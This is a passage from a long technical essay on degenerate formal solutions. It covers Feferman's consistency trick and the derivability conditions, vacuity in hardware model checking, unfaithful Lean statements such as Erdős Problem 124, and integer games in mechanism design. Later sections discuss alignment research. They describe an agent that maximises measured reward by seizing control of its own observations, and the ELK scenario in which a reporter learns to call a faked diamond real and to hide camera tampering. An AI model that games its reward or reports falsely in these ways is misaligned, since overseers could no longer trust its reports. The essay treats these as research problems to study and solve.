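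However, a strict order of priority can make the agent useless again. If safety always comes first, the agent considers its task only when choosing among equally safe actions. Suppose delivering a parcel carries a one-in-a-billion risk of damaging the shutdown button and staying in the depot carries none. The agent will stay in the depot, however valuable the parcel is. To avoid this, a designer has to decide how large a risk the agent may ignore in order to do useful work.

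## How logic, formal verification and economics excluded degenerate solutions

Logicians, hardware engineers and economists all encountered degenerate solutions, and each field changed its requirements to exclude them. Logicians found a way of describing PA's axioms that lets PA prove its own consistency. Engineers found that a chip could satisfy some specifications only because the events described in those specifications never happened in it. Economists had designed procedures in which every equilibrium gave the right result, but some of these worked by ensuring that large parts of the game had no equilibrium.

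### A description of PA that makes its consistency provable

To write Con(PA) as a sentence of arithmetic, a logician needs a formula that is true of exactly those numbers that encode axioms of PA. The usual formula, Ax(n), describes a mechanical check. Solomon Feferman (1960), in *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting*, considered another formula, written here as Ax*(n):

n encodes an axiom of PA, and no contradiction follows from the axioms of PA with codes up to n.

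If PA is consistent, the second clause is true of every axiom, so the two formulas are true of the same numbers. PA can also prove the second clause for each individual axiom, because it can prove the consistency of any particular finite set of its axioms.

Let Con* be the statement that no contradiction follows from the axioms described by Ax*. PA proves Con* as follows:

1. Suppose that a contradiction does follow. Its proof is finite and uses finitely many axioms. Let n be the largest of their codes. (The proof must use some axiom, since PA can prove that pure logic is consistent.)
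2. Since n satisfies Ax*, no contradiction follows from the axioms with codes up to n.
3. But every axiom in the proof has a code up to n, so a contradiction does follow from them. The supposition in step 1 is therefore false.

This proof uses no special facts about PA's axioms, so it would work equally well for a list that contained 0 = 1. If a contradiction first appeared with the fortieth axiom, Ax* would keep the first 39 and drop the rest. Con* therefore means only that a list cut short before its first contradiction contains no contradiction. To derive Con(PA) from Con*, PA would have to prove that Ax* drops none of its axioms, and it can't do this without proving Con(PA) itself, so nobody regards the result as a refutation of Gödel.

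A parent agent could not use Ax* to overcome the Löbian obstacle either. In the register example, the successor writes a pair of numbers once its proof checker accepts a proof. An ordinary checker applies Ax, and PA cannot prove that this checker accepts only proofs from axioms that satisfy Ax*. A checker that tested the second clause of Ax* directly would never accept an axiom, because its search for contradictions would never end.

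As Feferman recalls in *My route to arithmetization*, he used the formula to show that PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is interpretable in PA, which means that PA can prove suitable translations of all the extended theory's theorems. He did not offer the formula as a real proof of consistency. Per Lindström later told him that there was a "two-line" proof of this interpretability result without the formula.

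### The derivability conditions

*Intensionality* (2010) credits Feferman with noticing a philosophical difference between Gödel's two theorems. For the first theorem, a formula only has to pick out the right axioms. The second is about whether PA can prove its own consistency, so it also matters whether the formula expresses what it means to be an axiom.

Logicians exclude degenerate solutions by placing conditions on the formula that expresses "φ is provable", called a provability predicate. The standard derivability conditions are the three facts about provability used in the proof of Löb's theorem. The first is that if PA proves φ, it also proves that φ is provable. The second is that PA proves that if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion. The third is that PA proves that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable. According to *A note on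 derivability conditions* (2019), the second condition comes from David Hilbert and Paul Bernays and the third from Löb. Löb's theorem and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem hold for any provability predicate that meets all three conditions.

Without such conditions, much cruder tricks than Feferman's would work. Suppose a logician counts φ as provable if it has a proof in PA and is not the sentence "0 = 1". If PA is consistent, this predicate picks out exactly the sentences provable in PA, and PA trivially proves that "0 = 1" is not among those it picks out. But the predicate fails the second condition. To meet it, PA would have to prove that no sentence and its negation both count as provable, because together they would make "0 = 1" count as provable too. This again amounts to proving Con(PA).

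Feferman's predicate is harder to fault. *Finite Kripke models and provability interpretations in quantified modal logic* (2026) notes that predicates of his type satisfy the first two conditions. They also satisfy a condition that often implies the third: if a computer search succeeds, PA can prove that it succeeds. An ordinary provability claim means that a search for a proof succeeds, so PA can prove the claim whenever it is true. A provability claim based on Ax* also means that certain axioms never lead to a contradiction, which no successful search can establish. PA can prove this for each particular axiom but not for all of them at once, so the third condition fails.

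Feferman followed his example with a general treatment that excluded it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Kurt Gödel* describes. In effect, the formula for the axioms must express that some computation puts n on the list, which is a form Ax can take but Ax* can't.

A drawback of this remedy is that Gödel's second theorem no longer applies to every formula that picks out the right axioms. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) gives Rosser predicates as another exception. Under a Rosser predicate, a proof of φ counts only if no proof of its negation is encoded by an equal or smaller number, and PA proves the corresponding consistency statement.

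Anyone who applies the theorem also has to check the conditions, which takes work. *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq* reports a computer-checked proof of Gödel's first theorem but leaves the second for later work. It describes the third condition as the hardest to prove.

The conditions themselves also need justification. The philosopher Michael Detlefsen argued in 1986 that Gödel's theorem rules out a proof of consistency only if every acceptable way of expressing consistency has the properties the theorem relies on. Logicians can easily explain what is wrong with Ax*, but it is harder to show that every future exception will be equally defective.

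### Willard's self-justifying theories

Dan Willard kept a recognisable form of the consistency statement and weakened the arithmetic. His theories can prove that 2 × 6 = 12, but not that every pair of numbers has a product. Logicians say that such theories don't recognise multiplication as total.

The restriction matters because Gödel's argument requires a theory to prove facts about very large numbers. Starting from 2, doubling n times gives a number with about n binary digits, while squaring n times gives one with about 2ⁿ. A theory encodes proofs as numbers, and the number encoding a proof that another proof exists can be far larger than the number encoding that other proof. If the theory cannot prove that numbers of this size exist, it may be unable to establish the third derivability condition.

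Willard calls his theories self-justifying, for example in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013). Each proves its own consistency trivially, from an axiom stating that no contradiction follows from the theory's axioms, including this one. Anyone can write down such an axiom, but adding it to PA produces an inconsistent theory, by Gödel's second theorem. Willard showed that some weaker theories remain consistent when they include it.

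An axiom stating that a theory is consistent is no evidence that it is, because an inconsistent theory could contain the same axiom. The evidence is Willard's consistency proof, which he carried out in a stronger theory. His position is similar to that of a designer who knows that PA is sound when the agent does not.

Giving up total multiplication doesn't always let a theory prove its own consistency. Willard's papers, many of which he lists in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018), include a version of Gödel's second theorem for theories with total addition but not total multiplication. His positive result for such theories concerns restricted proofs, which can't freely prove a lemma and then reuse it. In PA the restriction doesn't change what is provable, because PA can show how to remove the lemmas from any proof. But removing them can make a proof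 enormously longer, and a theory that can't show that numbers that large exist can't show that the longer proof exists.

A tiling agent that used Willard's approach would lose more than the occasional theorem, because planning on a computer often requires general facts about running times and memory that involve multiplication. The agent would also still lack an assurance of soundness, which it needs for goals more complicated than the register puzzle.

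### Consistency as a scheme

In *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), Sergei Artemov keeps the axioms and their description unchanged. He argues that Con(PA) distorts the original idea of consistency and that PA can prove its own consistency, properly stated.

His argument uses nonstandard models, which contain "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Con(PA) refers to all numbers, so in such a model it also says that no nonstandard number encodes a proof of a contradiction. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) explains that this makes Con(PA) stronger than the original claim, which was about ordinary finite sequences of formulas. Artemov therefore represents consistency by an infinite list of statements, which he calls a scheme:

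0 does not encode a proof of a contradiction; 1 does not encode a proof of a contradiction; 2 does not encode a proof of a contradiction; …

PA's principle of induction is also a scheme, with one axiom for each formula. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) defines a proof of a scheme as a pair consisting of a selector and a verifier. The selector is a simple kind of program that takes n and returns a PA proof of statement n. The verifier is a single PA proof that the selector does this for every n. Both are finite, and a computer can check whether a given pair proves a given scheme.

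Artemov's selector takes the sequence of formulas that n encodes. PA cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. The selector picks a level that covers the whole sequence and produces a proof that, if the sequence is a valid PA proof, every formula in it is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, the sequence cannot be a valid proof that contains it.

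The definition also allows a much less informative selector, based on the argument Weaver used against the requirement of quantified belief. If n does not encode a contradiction, the selector writes out the calculation that confirms this. If it does, the selector extends the contradiction to a proof of statement n. This construction also works for an inconsistent theory that includes PA, so the existence of a selector proof does not show that a theory is consistent.

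A related argument limits what selector proofs can show about other theories. Suppose PA has a selector proof that some theory S is consistent:

1. If a number n encoded a contradiction in S, PA could confirm this by calculation.
2. The selector would also return a PA proof that n does not encode a contradiction in S.
3. PA would then be inconsistent.

So the selector proof shows only that S is consistent if PA is. When S is PA, the result is that PA is consistent if PA is consistent. In *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) describes a firm upper limit on Artemov's programme but thinks selector proofs may be useful for relative consistency results.

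A selector proof still requires more than an ordinary proof of each statement in a scheme. Gadsby gives examples of schemes that have no selector proof in PA even though PA proves every statement in them. But *Provability of Consistency* (2026) says that adding selector proofs to PA gives no new theorems, and Con(PA) remains unprovable.

Artemov is right that mathematicians often use schemes, and it is reasonable to ask whether a scheme captures what Hilbert meant by consistency. But a parent agent that must approve a successor needs the single general statement, because it has to rely on proofs that neither agent has found yet.

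### Specifications that hold because nothing happens

Hardware engineers use model checkers, programs that test whether a model of a system satisfies a formal specification in every possible run. A common specification is "every request is followed by a grant", where a component requests access to a resource such as shared memory and a controller grants it. *LASA* (2025) uses this example to explain vacuity. If a wiring mistake prevents any component from ever sending a request, the specification holds even if the controller cannot grant anything.

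The statement "every request is followed by a grant" is true of a system with no requests, so the model checker is right to accept it. Engineers can easily miss the mistake, because a successful check normally just reports success, while a failed one usually produces a counterexample they can study.

In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM described the problem of trivially true formulas and gave a method for detecting them. In their experience, typically about 20% of formulas were trivially true in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They said that these cases always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the model of its environment.

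Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi generalised the method. Under their definition, a system satisfies a formula vacuously if some part of the formula could be replaced with anything else and the formula would still be true. There are infinitely many possible replacements, but if the part occurs only once, it is enough to try the one that makes the formula hardest to satisfy, which is either "true" or "false".

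In the example, the model checker first replaces "a grant follows" with "false". The specification then becomes "no request is ever sent". If this is true of the system, the original specification was vacuous. Next, the model checker replaces "a request is sent" with "true", which gives "at every moment, a grant will follow". This is true of a controller that keeps issuing grants whether or not there are requests. Such a controller may be broken, or it may be designed to give each component a turn, so an engineer has to decide which is the case.

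Checking whether each part of the formula matters takes roughly one extra run of the model checker per part. It can take more computation when the same part occurs several times. *LASA* reports that for CTL, a widely used specification language, checking whether such a part matters is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) applies the idea to recorded or simulated behaviour. Its specification requires every request in the first five units of time to receive an acknowledgement within ten units. The method alters the formula to identify runs with no requests, which would satisfy the specification whatever response it required.

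Researchers have since disagreed about what should count as vacuous. Beer and colleagues' definition depends on the formula's syntax, and *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) discusses later definitions based on the formula's meaning. None of these checks can show that a specification is complete. A system in which one component sends only one request and receives a grant would pass both replacement tests, but an engineer would learn little from this about how the controller handles heavy use.

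### Machine proofs of the wrong conjecture

The same kind of mistake now occurs in mathematics, where AI systems write proofs in formal languages such as Lean. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks every step of a proof. But as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, the kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement matches the problem a mathematician had in mind.

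In one example, from a set of combinatorics problems, a formal statement assumed that N was the smallest period of a word, meaning the smallest shift at which its letters repeat. But under the formal definition every word has period 0, so no positive N could be the smallest. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and a prover could derive any conclusion from them. The statement was vacuously true, as a requirement about requests is when no request is ever sent.

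The best-known recent case concerns Problem 124 on a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. At the end of November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, an AI prover made by the company Harmonic, overnight on several problems that the site listed as open. He woke to an email saying that Aristotle had solved Problem 124, as he recounts in *Formalization of Erdős problems*.

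The problem starts with different whole numbers d₁, d₂, …, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because ½ + ⅓ + ⅙ = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of the chosen numbers, using each power of each number at most once. For example, 20 = 3 + 9 + 1 + 7, where 1 is the zeroth power of 7.

The answer is yes, and the proof is short:

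1. List all the available powers in increasing order, starting with a 1 for each base.
2. Let t be any power on the list that is greater than 1. For a base d, the powers smaller than t add up to at least (t − 1)/(d − 1), by the formula for a geometric series.
3. Adding this up over all the bases gives at least t − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1.
4. So no power is more than 1 greater than the sum of the powers before it. By a known result, Brown's criterion, every positive integer is then a sum of distinct entries on the list.

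The version in a 1996 paper by Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Winnie Li is harder because it excludes the smallest powers, including the 1s. The sum in step 2 therefore falls short by a fixed amount, and the argument can fail. Erdős restated the problem with different conditions in two 1997 collections. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion.

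Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, confirmed in the online thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025) that the proof correctly answers a question Erdős asked in at least one source. But he said that Aristotle had solved the easier of two versions, and that the proof appears to have no bearing on the harder one. He speculated that Erdős may have miswritten the problem. On the other hand, the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that it was overlooked.

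Aristotle's proof is therefore a degenerate solution only if the informal problem was the harder version. The formal statement Aristotle received contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof did not use it, so even a perfect translation of the 1997 text into Lean would have had the same easy proof. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the current formal version, states the easy case and the harder cases separately.

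### How often formal statements miss their target

Problem 124 comes from Formal Conjectures, a public collection of mathematical statements in Lean that Google DeepMind started in May 2025. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) divides unfaithful statements into three groups by whether the error comes from the translation, details the informal text leaves unstated, or the informal text itself. Alexeev gives Problem 480 as an example of a translation error, because someone had written m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. In Problem 56, an assumption was only implicit. The known counterexample uses a parameter of 212, but Aristotle found a trivial one with numbers as small as 2.

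Reviewers checked 100 statements from the collection after its release and found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven differed slightly in meaning from the originals but were at least as hard, and four were impossible to prove. The other three were weaker than intended, and only these could give a prover credit for an easier result. An unfaithful statement is therefore more likely to waste a prover's effort than to produce a false success.

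The rate was higher for research papers in one recent project. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that mathematicians translated by hand and reviewed. Several AI systems then checked the translations again, which uncovered mistakes in 11. In seven other cases the translation was right but the theorem was false as printed, usually because it lacked a trivial assumption. The team corrected the problems before releasing the dataset.

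Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five well-known collections. Their software produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a mechanical proof of an error, such as a counterexample or a contradiction among the assumptions. Several of the versions contain the same problems, so these figures are not error rates.

Errors are much more common among problems that a machine has already "solved". For *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran an AI system on 700 open Erdős problems in December 2025. The system wrote ordinary mathematical prose instead of Lean. Of the 200 answers that human graders could classify, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those addressed the problem Erdős had intended. Most of the other 50 depended on a misunderstood convention, because nobody had given the system the website's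 definitions. Some depended on flaws in the website or in Erdős's own text.

About 79% of the correct answers missed the intended problem, although those 50 problems were only 7% of the 700. A flawed statement is often much easier to solve than the problem it replaced, and a system that tries every statement will solve the easy ones first. Flawed statements are therefore far more common among the solved problems than in the whole collection.

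The Formal Conjectures maintainers run automated provers on the collection and ask them to disprove statements as well as prove them. When a prover unexpectedly succeeds, the maintainers check the statement by hand, and most of these checks reveal a flawed statement. The collection also includes more than 2,000 test statements to check that definitions behave correctly in simple cases. Writing statements before anyone has a proof helps too. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question about polynomials, a formal proof confirmed it against a statement already in the collection, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the result.

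Excluding degenerate solutions mainly takes expert time. Feng and colleagues spent longer checking whether a solution was already known and whether it addressed the intended problem than on any other step. AI systems can miss errors when they review their own statements. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes building a library of statistical theory in Lean, reports that three false statements survived several rounds of AI review. The system kept failing to prove them and proposed larger and larger changes to the proofs, until a human constructed counterexamples.

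### Economic mechanisms that work by having no equilibrium

Economists who study implementation start with a social choice rule, which specifies the right outcomes for every combination of people's preferences. A town might have a rule for choosing where to build a bridge. The planner doesn't know what people want, and people may lie about it, so the planner designs a game, called a mechanism, in which people send messages that determine the outcome. The formal requirement is that every equilibrium of the game leads to a right outcome. An equilibrium is a combination of messages in which no one can gain by changing only their own message.

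The requirement covers every equilibrium because a game can have bad ones. For example, if everybody tells the same lie, each person may have nothing to gain by being the only one to tell the truth.

In the 1970s Eric Maskin found general conditions under which a planner with at least three participants can meet the requirement. The standard construction asks each person to report everyone's preferences, suggest an outcome and name a whole number. If all the reports agree, the planner follows the rule. If only one person disagrees, special provisions prevent anyone from gaining by a false report. If more people disagree, the person who named the largest number chooses the outcome.

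This last part is an integer game. Suppose two people want the bridge in different places and whoever names the larger number decides. If one says 10 and the other 12, the first would prefer to have said 13, and the second would then prefer 14. Since there is no largest number, the game has no equilibrium.

The claim "every equilibrium leads to a right outcome" is therefore true of the integer game only because the game has no equilibria, just as "every request is followed by a grant" is true of a system without requests. The planner has proved nothing about what people would do if they reached this part of the mechanism. They would still have to name numbers, and the theory does not predict which bridge the town would then get.

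The difficulty remains when people must choose from a finite set of numbers. In a modulo game, the sum of their numbers is divided by a fixed number, and the remainder decides who wins. No fixed choice of numbers is an equilibrium, because a loser could always win by switching to a different number. But the game has equilibria in which people choose at random, as in rock, paper, scissors, and these can lead to wrong outcomes. A mechanism that uses a modulo game therefore meets the requirement only if the economist ignores random choices.

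Matthew Jackson criticised these constructions in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies* (1992). The paper uses a different prediction about behaviour, that people avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well whatever other people do, and better in at least one case. Jackson showed that with no limits on the mechanism, a planner could implement almost any rule under this assumption, which suggested that the requirement was flawed.

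The following invented payoffs show how such a mechanism can work. Another player chooses left or right, and n can be any positive whole number:

| Message | Payoff if the other player chooses left | Payoff if the other player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 5 | 1 |
| Lie number n | 10 − 1/n | 0 |

Every lie is dominated by the next one, which has a slightly higher payoff if the other player chooses left and the same payoff if the other player chooses right. The truth is not dominated, because it has a higher payoff than any lie if the other player chooses right. A theory that excludes dominated strategies therefore predicts that the player will tell the truth. This prediction makes no sense, because a player who expects the other to choose left expects a payoff of 5 from the truth and at least 9 from any lie.

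Jackson's remedy was to consider only bounded mechanisms, in which every dominated strategy is dominated by one that is not itself dominated. The game in the table isn't bounded, because every strategy that dominates a lie is itself a dominated lie. If the planner allows only 100 lies, the game becomes bounded. The hundredth lie has a payoff of 9.99 on the left and no strategy dominates it, so the theory no longer predicts truth-telling.

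The restriction is clearly justified, since it requires a sensible alternative to any strategy the theory rules out. It also greatly reduces what a planner can do. Jackson found that if a rule always selects a single outcome, a bounded mechanism can implement it in undominated strategies only if the rule is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. An earlier theorem of Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite shows that if there are at least three possible outcomes and people may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rules are those that always follow one person's wishes.

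Economists can sometimes find better mechanisms by studying narrower problems. *Price & Choose* (2022) presents a mechanism with payments between participants and recommends it as natural and bounded, unlike designs that use integer games and unlimited sets of messages.

Having people act in stages can also rule out bad equilibria. John Moore and Rafael Repullo designed staged mechanisms that implement almost any rule, provided that the participants know each other's preferences. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), Philippe Aghion, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues later showed that if a rule fails one of Maskin's original conditions, bad equilibria appear when this knowledge is imperfect, however slightly.

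One of the field's main unsolved problems, according to the same survey, is implementation by "nice" mechanisms when people lack full information about each other. "Nice" here means finite and direct, where a direct mechanism simply asks people for their private information.

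## Tests of whether a formal solution addresses the informal problem

Logicians agreed that Feferman's formula did not give a real proof of consistency, so they only had to find a condition that excluded it. Researchers who study the tiling problem have no such agreement. Slepnev thought that his agent A cheats but could not name the principle it breaks, and someone else might reply that it therefore doesn't cheat. Settling this requires some idea of what a formal solution is for, and some way to test one beyond checking its proof.

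### What a formal solution is for

One view is that whatever meets the stated requirements is a solution, and anyone who objects has to name a missing requirement. Slepnev takes this view in part of *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem*, when he defends A against the charge of breaking the Vingean principle. The rule keeps disputes manageable because anyone can check a proof against the list of requirements, and critics can't dismiss a proposal just because they find it ugly.

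People can often recognise a cheat before they can define one. Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) gives the example of early modern cryptography, when researchers worked by telling stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. They only gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security, which requires, roughly, that an encrypted message reveal nothing useful about its contents to an eavesdropper with limited computing power. In interactive proofs, where one party tries to convince another of a claim, they also had an intuitive notion of "cheating" before they had a formal one.

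Suppose the only stated requirement for a cipher were that no eavesdropper can recover the whole message. A cipher that encrypts only the first half of every message would meet it. A critic would be right to call this cheating, even without a definition of security to cite.

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) treat formal problems mainly as a way to become less confused. They want researchers to understand precisely what problem a system should solve and why a practical system will solve it. Researchers can work on the first question before the system exists.

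Their example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because in chess, unlike a calculation, no move follows necessarily from the last. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible games and works backwards from the results. No computer can build the full tree, so his method is useless as a program, but it gave programmers the concepts they needed to explain why a practical shortcut should work.

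On this view, a degenerate solution reveals a flaw in how the problem was stated. Soares and Fallenstein reason this way about Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by the rewards it receives through its observations. They call it the type of formalisation they are looking for, but an agent could score very well by seizing control of its own observations. They conclude that a better measure must score what happens in the world.

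That unsatisfactory answer, like the earlier ones, leads to a more specific problem. Suppose the goal is to have as much diamond as possible. The designer describes diamond in terms of atoms, but the agent's model of the world may be an arbitrary computer program with no obvious atoms in it. The designer then has to find the atoms in the program, a problem Soares and Fallenstein call ontology identification.

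It is hard for a formal solution to fail if the standard is whether it teaches somebody something, since almost any mistaken formalisation does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's distinction between technical and fundamental solutions helps because it let them publish parametric polymorphism for what it showed without claiming that the search for a fundamental solution was over.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, prefers requirements about performance. She first looks for precise criteria such that any algorithm meeting them would be safe, then for algorithms that provably meet them. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* contrasts this with the more popular approach of starting from an algorithm and working out how to make it safe. Kosoy gives her own overview in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023).

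Many of these criteria concern regret, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best policy for its environment. If the best policy would earn 90 points and the agent earns 70 while learning, its regret is 20. A regret bound is a proof that the shortfall stays below some limit. The bound doesn't restrict how the agent reasons, so A's odd way of choosing B would not count against A. If A seems unsatisfactory, the fault must be in the range of situations used to score it in Slepnev's game.

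Performance criteria can also be trivial to satisfy. A comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* claims that for any reasonable learning algorithm, Bayesian regret must approach zero "relatively to some natural prior". Bayesian regret is an average over possible environments, weighted by the prior. Under a prior like Leike and Hutter's dogmatic one, an agent that does nothing can have almost no regret, so this criterion also depends on which priors count as "natural".

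Commenters on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* point out that in games with several players, the best strategy also depends on which opponents exist. A researcher who judges agents only by performance still has to choose the environments and opponents, and that choice can contain the loophole.

### Changing a feature that should not matter

A simple test of a proposal is to change a feature of the formal problem that has no counterpart in the informal one. If the solution stops working, it probably depended on that feature. Vacuity checks in hardware verification similarly replace part of a specification and rerun the model checker.

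Soares and Fallenstein describe a case that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002. A program that improves designs by variation and selection was supposed to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. Instead, it turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A search program found this loophole rather than a researcher, but the same test applies. The circuit would have no signal to amplify in a room with no computers, and an oscillator is supposed to work without a computer nearby.

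Parametric polymorphism fails this kind of test. In that construction, every agent uses one theory, which contains an unknown number κ, and approves actions that are safe for κ steps. The informal problem has nothing to do with an unknown number, so a designer might try telling the agents what κ is. Suppose the designer adds the axiom κ = 5 to the theory:

1. The theory now proves that κ = 5, and it can verify that it proves this.
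2. The theory also proves that κ is positive. Its special axioms then apply, and whatever it proves about κ must also hold for κ − 1.
3. So κ − 1 = 5 as well, which contradicts κ = 5.

The same argument works for any other positive number. Setting κ to 0 avoids the contradiction, because the special axioms no longer apply. But every action is safe for zero steps, so the agent would approve anything. The construction works only if the agents never find out what κ is.

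The hard part of the test is deciding which features should not matter. FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, still cooperates with a copy whose code someone has rewritten, but it can't work if the opponent's code is hidden. Rapoport's original question was about players who know each other to be rational, and letting the players read each other's source code is one way to give them that knowledge. Some people will see this access to source code as a harmless simplification, and others as the feature that makes the problem solvable.

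### Finding where the difficulty went

Another test is to identify the inference that made the informal problem hard, then check whether the solution's proof establishes it, assumes it, or does not need it.

In their own tiling theorem, Demski and colleagues traced an agent's trust in its later self to an assumption about how highly it values its future choices. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* made a similar point about one of Kosoy's example schemes, which moves part of the problem from the machine to the people using it because they need to behave well in certain ways, such as giving well-calibrated estimates of the chance of success.

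A solution that gets by without the hard inference is more difficult to judge. FairBot and A are both of this type.

The conclusion that two FairBots cooperate follows from their code, without assuming that either cooperates. The proof still looks like a trick, because neither program seems to have an independent reason to begin. FairBot searches for a proof instead of simulating its opponent, which avoids an endless series of simulations. Nothing of value is lost, because the simulation was only a means of predicting the opponent.

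A also avoids the hard inference, but it does so by removing the successor's judgement, which researchers wanted an agent to be able to trust.

The two cases differ in whether the missing step was part of the goal or just one way of reaching it. Both proposals meet their formal requirements, so a researcher has to go back to the informal problem to tell which it was.

### Builders and breakers

Researchers can also look for a counterexample before anyone has found a suspicious solution. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this process at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as a game between a builder, who proposes an algorithm, and a breaker, who looks for a way it could fail.

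Their informal problem concerns an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor would have to account for the tampering to predict the video correctly, but people watching the video would not see it. The researchers want to train another component, the reporter, to truthfully answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" using the predictor's information.

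The report goes through several rounds, of which these are the first four:

1. The builder trains the reporter on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. The breaker replies that this might produce a reporter that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. It would give the right answers in training and then call a convincing fake a diamond.
2. The builder asks a person to operate the vault, try to fool other people and supply the true answers. The breaker describes a reporter that imitates an extremely careful observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of. It would still miss a trick based on physics that no person understands.
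3. The builder uses AI assistants to extend people's understanding. The breaker points out that this might take far more computation than training the vault's system did, and the researchers want a method that adds little to the cost.
4. The builder searches directly for the model of the world that would allow people to make the best predictions, and people adopt it. The breaker answers that the best model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, so people would not know how to use it to answer the question.

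After the last reply, people again have a model that makes excellent predictions, but they can't tell what it implies about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this brings them back to where they started, although they see ways to continue.

To win, the breaker needs a case in which the reporter understands the question and the system has the information to answer it correctly, but the reporter's answer is clearly wrong. The case can be simplified. In the report's main example, both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Real systems are unlikely to be this simple, but such a system is possible, so a method that is supposed to work in the worst case has to handle it.

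This procedure makes it hard for degenerate solutions to succeed, because the breaker can appeal directly to the informal problem instead of a fixed list of formal requirements. For example, the breaker can object that the diamond is gone and the reporter claims that it is there. If Slepnev's game had worked this way, a breaker could have objected that A's later instances would ignore any better method of choosing successors, whether or not A lost points as a result.

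In return, the participants have to agree on which failures are plausible. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes how he checks his own stories by adding detail. He once imagined an AI system that predicts everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms. The story was inconsistent, because the computer would have to simulate itself in full detail along with everything else. When he replaced the atoms with a less detailed but still unfamiliar model, the same failure occurred, so the inconsistent detail was not essential to the story.

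Rohin Shah asked in a comment how Christiano decides that a story is good enough to justify abandoning an algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, which he called a low bar. He thinks the method will at best give researchers some convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible way for the algorithm to go wrong, rather than a proof of safety.

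The method can also succeed by showing that a problem may be unsolvable. ARC's researchers would count it as progress to find a single test case that defeats every algorithm they can think of and makes them doubt that a solution exists.

### When different definitions agree

Sometimes people can argue that a formal definition matches an informal idea exactly. The best-known example comes from the logician Georg Kreisel, who in 1967 considered what it means for a statement to be logically valid, that is, true because of its form alone, whatever its words refer to. His squeezing argument has three steps:

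1. Every statement that the standard rules of logic can prove is valid in the informal sense, because each rule obviously preserves truth.
2. Every statement that is valid in the informal sense is true in all the mathematical structures that logicians call models. A model in which it was false would be a counterexample.
3. By Gödel's completeness theorem, the standard rules can prove every statement that is true in all models.

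The informal idea lies between two formal ones, and the theorem shows that those two coincide, so all three cover the same statements. (The argument applies to first-order logic, in which "for every" ranges over objects but not over their properties.) Only the last step, the theorem, is mathematical. People have to understand the informal idea well enough to see that the other steps are true, but those steps are much easier to accept than a bare claim that the definition is correct.

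To squeeze the idea of well-founded trust between agents, a researcher would need one condition that is clearly sufficient for trust and another that is clearly necessary. It is sufficient that a parent has simulated everything its successor will do, and it is necessary that the parent cannot prove the successor will fail. These conditions are far apart, and the tiling problem is about the cases in between.

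A weaker form of the test is whether people who start from different ideas arrive at the same definition. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined computable functions in very different ways, Church with a formal language for functions and Turing with an imaginary machine. Both definitions covered the same functions, which helped persuade mathematicians that they had found the right concept.

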